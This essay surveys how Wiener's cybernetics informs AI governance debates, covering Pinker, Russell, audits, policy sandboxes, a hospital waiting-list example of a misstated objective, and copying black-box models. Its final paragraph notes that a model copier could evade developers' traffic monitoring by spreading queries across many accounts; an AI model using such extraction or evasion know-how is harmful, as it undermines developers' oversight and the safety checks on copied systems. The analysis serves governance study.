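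In *The Road to a Social Cybernetics*, Mueller (2026) expects people to keep asking for another 20 to 30 years whether society resembles a machine or an animal. He has not yet proposed a remedy, and in *Control* he writes that a true cybernetics of society remains to be developed. His argument is still useful for criticising proposals that assume everyone has the same goal.

Hui's volume collects histories of cybernetics in several countries, including Poland and Japan. Hui credits cybernetics with the hope that machines would take over inhuman work and free people for better things. Wiener shared this hope but thought it would fail in a society that valued only buying and selling. Hui wants people to learn from these histories and then go beyond cybernetics. He warns that applying cybernetics in politics tends to produce police states.

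He calls China's one-child policy an implicit application of cybernetics. The missile engineer Song Jian used control theory to make population forecasts that supported the policy. When the policy began, around 1980, births per woman had already fallen by more than half in a decade. The government kept it until 2015, long after fertility had dropped below replacement level. Officials enforced it with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions, and families had no effective way to contest it. The government had a target, forecasts and a strong means of correction, but it responded very late to new figures and hardly at all to the people affected.

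### The argument in *Possible Minds*

According to *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review of *Possible Minds*, John Brockman asked his contributors how current ideas about AI confirm or contest Wiener's concerns, and they disagreed widely. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), in *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*, calls *The Human Use of Human Beings* remarkably prescient and remarkably wrong. He thinks Wiener went wrong when he extended cybernetics to human beings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks our situation may be worse than anything Wiener feared.

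The historian David Kaiser finds many of Wiener's arguments closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first, because Wiener never fully accepted Claude Shannon's idea of information as bits without meaning. His reluctance may be an advantage for governance. If a regulator receives 10,000 pages of sales brochures and one page from an engineer about a faulty brake, the engineer's page should change what the regulator does, even though the brochures contain far more bits.

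Kirkus Reviews says that Wiener worried mainly about powerful men using technology to oppress others, and that he failed to foresee that AI itself might become the main worry. This fits most of his 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, but not his 1960 article. Even in the book, Wiener warns that a learning machine need not make decisions people would accept, a warning Pinker quotes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

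The computer scientist Daniel Hillis combines the two worries in *Possible Minds*, where he describes companies and nation states as hybrid superintelligences whose goals do not always match the interests of the people who created them. Wiener had similarly written that an organisation can be a machine even if its parts are flesh and blood. This raises a difficulty for Russell, because a company that builds an assistant to learn its users' preferences may also want it to sell them things.

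The psychologist Steven Pinker uses Wiener to argue against much of the alarm about AI. He starts from Wiener's idea that laws, customs and media give a society feedback. He sees a tension in Wiener between the defence of an open society and the dread of runaway technology. Pinker argues that a society with good feedback can bring technology under control, so people should worry about norms and institutions rather than the technology itself.

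But Wiener did not think society had good feedback, so he could consistently want an open society and fear what the existing one would do with its machines. Pinker trusts present institutions much more than Wiener did.

Pinker notes that governments jailed and executed writers when people wrote with quills, and that today the most technologically advanced countries usually score best on human rights. This is good evidence that technology does not cause repression by itself, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help governments that are already repressive. China, for example, has both advanced technology and tight political control.

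He also calls the fear of misstated goals self-refuting. He argues that it requires people to be clever enough to build an extremely powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and the AI to be brilliant but make elementary blunders. His point about testing is fair, though a test can miss conditions that arise only in use.

The point about blunders is less convincing. Pinker himself says that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, a machine could fully understand what people would prefer and still pursue the goal they gave it. His description of AI systems as unable to reason in steps was also much truer in 2019 than it is now.

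### Control, audits and pace in recent work

More recent writers often cite Wiener for a definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) credits him with treating control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate behaviour towards a goal. It argues that concepts from this tradition are too technical and rigid to capture the political and economic effects of AI, and proposes a broader concept. This criticism is reasonable for control engineering but less fair to Wiener, whose *Cybernetics* also discusses newspaper owners and markets.

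*Measuring the Machine* (2026) begins with Wiener's feedback and moves on to second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system under study. It treats training a language model on people's ratings as close to Wiener's feedback, which nudges outputs towards a desired state. One of its second-order examples is the policy sandbox, where regulators, developers or communities repeatedly test a system before its release, so that the rules and the system can change together. A sandbox has this advantage only if the regulators are free to change the rules. If they can only check the system against a fixed list, the sandbox provides much the same kind of feedback as a thermostat.

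Other writers treat Wiener as a prophet. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) places him among those who warned about AI before it had a name, and says that the atomic bomb was a starting point for his critical view of technology. But in *Cybernetics*, right after the sentence this history quotes, Wiener recalled seeing the social importance of automatic machines "long before Nagasaki". The bomb did change how he dealt with the military.

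*What Isn’t Cybernetics?* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy think tank, draws on two chapters of *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the 1954 edition omitted. In one of them, Wiener compared the Soviet state to the historical Church as a closed and rigid institution. The essay infers that he feared a technological theocracy that would unite church and state worldwide, and it looks to a spiritual order that could resist totalitarianism for protection.

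The lost chapters support the comparison but not the planetary theocracy, which the essay bases partly on a guess about what Wiener must have known about Soviet ideology. The protection the essay proposes would also have surprised him, because he feared institutions that claimed spiritual authority and put his hopes in open communication.

*It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026), an earlier essay from the same think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone can steer something that reacts to being steered. This is a good question for regulators, and Dubarle raised it in 1948.

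These works use Wiener more for a definition or an early warning than for a policy. Applying him to audits or the pace of AI development means working from his argument about delay. If an audit takes eight weeks and the developer changes the system every two weeks, the finished report describes a version that is four updates old. The developer can wait for each report, which slows the work, or the auditor can look for a quicker way to tell which updates matter. Wiener's argument supports waiting when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, but it does not justify the same delay for a low-risk system such as a spelling checker.

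### One waiting list, three diagnoses

The approaches are easiest to compare using a single example. A hospital has one operating theatre and asks an AI system to minimise patients' average wait. Ten patients need one-hour operations and one needs a ten-hour operation. The average wait is 5 hours if the short operations go first and about 13 if the long one does. The system therefore always puts the long operation last, and if enough new short cases arrive every day, the patient who needs it never gets it.

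| Approach | What went wrong | Remedy | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (Russell) | The objective left out how ill people are | A system that treats the objective as uncertain and asks | Someone who can answer correctly and in time |
| Institutions (Dobbe and colleagues) | The patient could not challenge the rule | A way for patients and staff to contest it | A hospital that has to respond |
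| Steering (Deutsch, Mueller) | Hospitals and the health ministry respond to each other's figures | Better measures, and feedback that binds the ministry | Honest information from people who may gain by hiding it |

The best place to start depends on why the hospital chose the rule. If the managers forgot about long operations, a system that asked them would probably solve the problem. Wiener's 1960 warning fits this case. If the ministry pays the hospital a bonus for short average waits, the managers may tell the system to carry on despite knowing about the long operations, which fits Wiener's writing on employers and the press. A patients' committee could then object, but the hospital might lose money by listening to it, and somebody would have to change the bonus.

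### The copies that governance leaves out

The governance arguments above use Wiener's ideas about feedback, learning or society, but not his method for copying a black box, which seems to be rarely used. Writers on self-reproduction tend to start from von Neumann, as *Self-Reproducing Ideas* does. That essay also cites a chapter in *Possible Minds* in which the physicist Neil Gershenfeld argues that the making of machines and machine thinking "lie in each other's futures". *What Isn't Cybernetics?* comes nearest to Wiener's own ideas. It discusses his claim that a person could in theory travel as a message, but in relation to the soul and personal identity, not the control of machines.

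These arguments therefore miss a problem that Wiener's method makes very clear, which is that people can control a machine without controlling its copies. A developer who discovers a fault can correct the original or switch it off, but if twenty other firms have copied its behaviour, their copies will keep running with the fault until somebody finds and corrects each one.

Approval of the original does not carry over to the copies. The earlier worked example showed that an approximate copy can be fairly close to its original on ordinary inputs and badly wrong on a rare large one. If the output were a drug dose, a patient could get less than half the right amount. An inspector would therefore have to test each copy deliberately on the rare cases that matter.

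The method also suggests that a regulator might look for copying in the inputs a system receives. Each weight takes many readings to measure, so someone copying a large system from outside would need to send it very many test inputs. A developer could watch for such traffic and report it, although a careful copier could spread the requests over many accounts.
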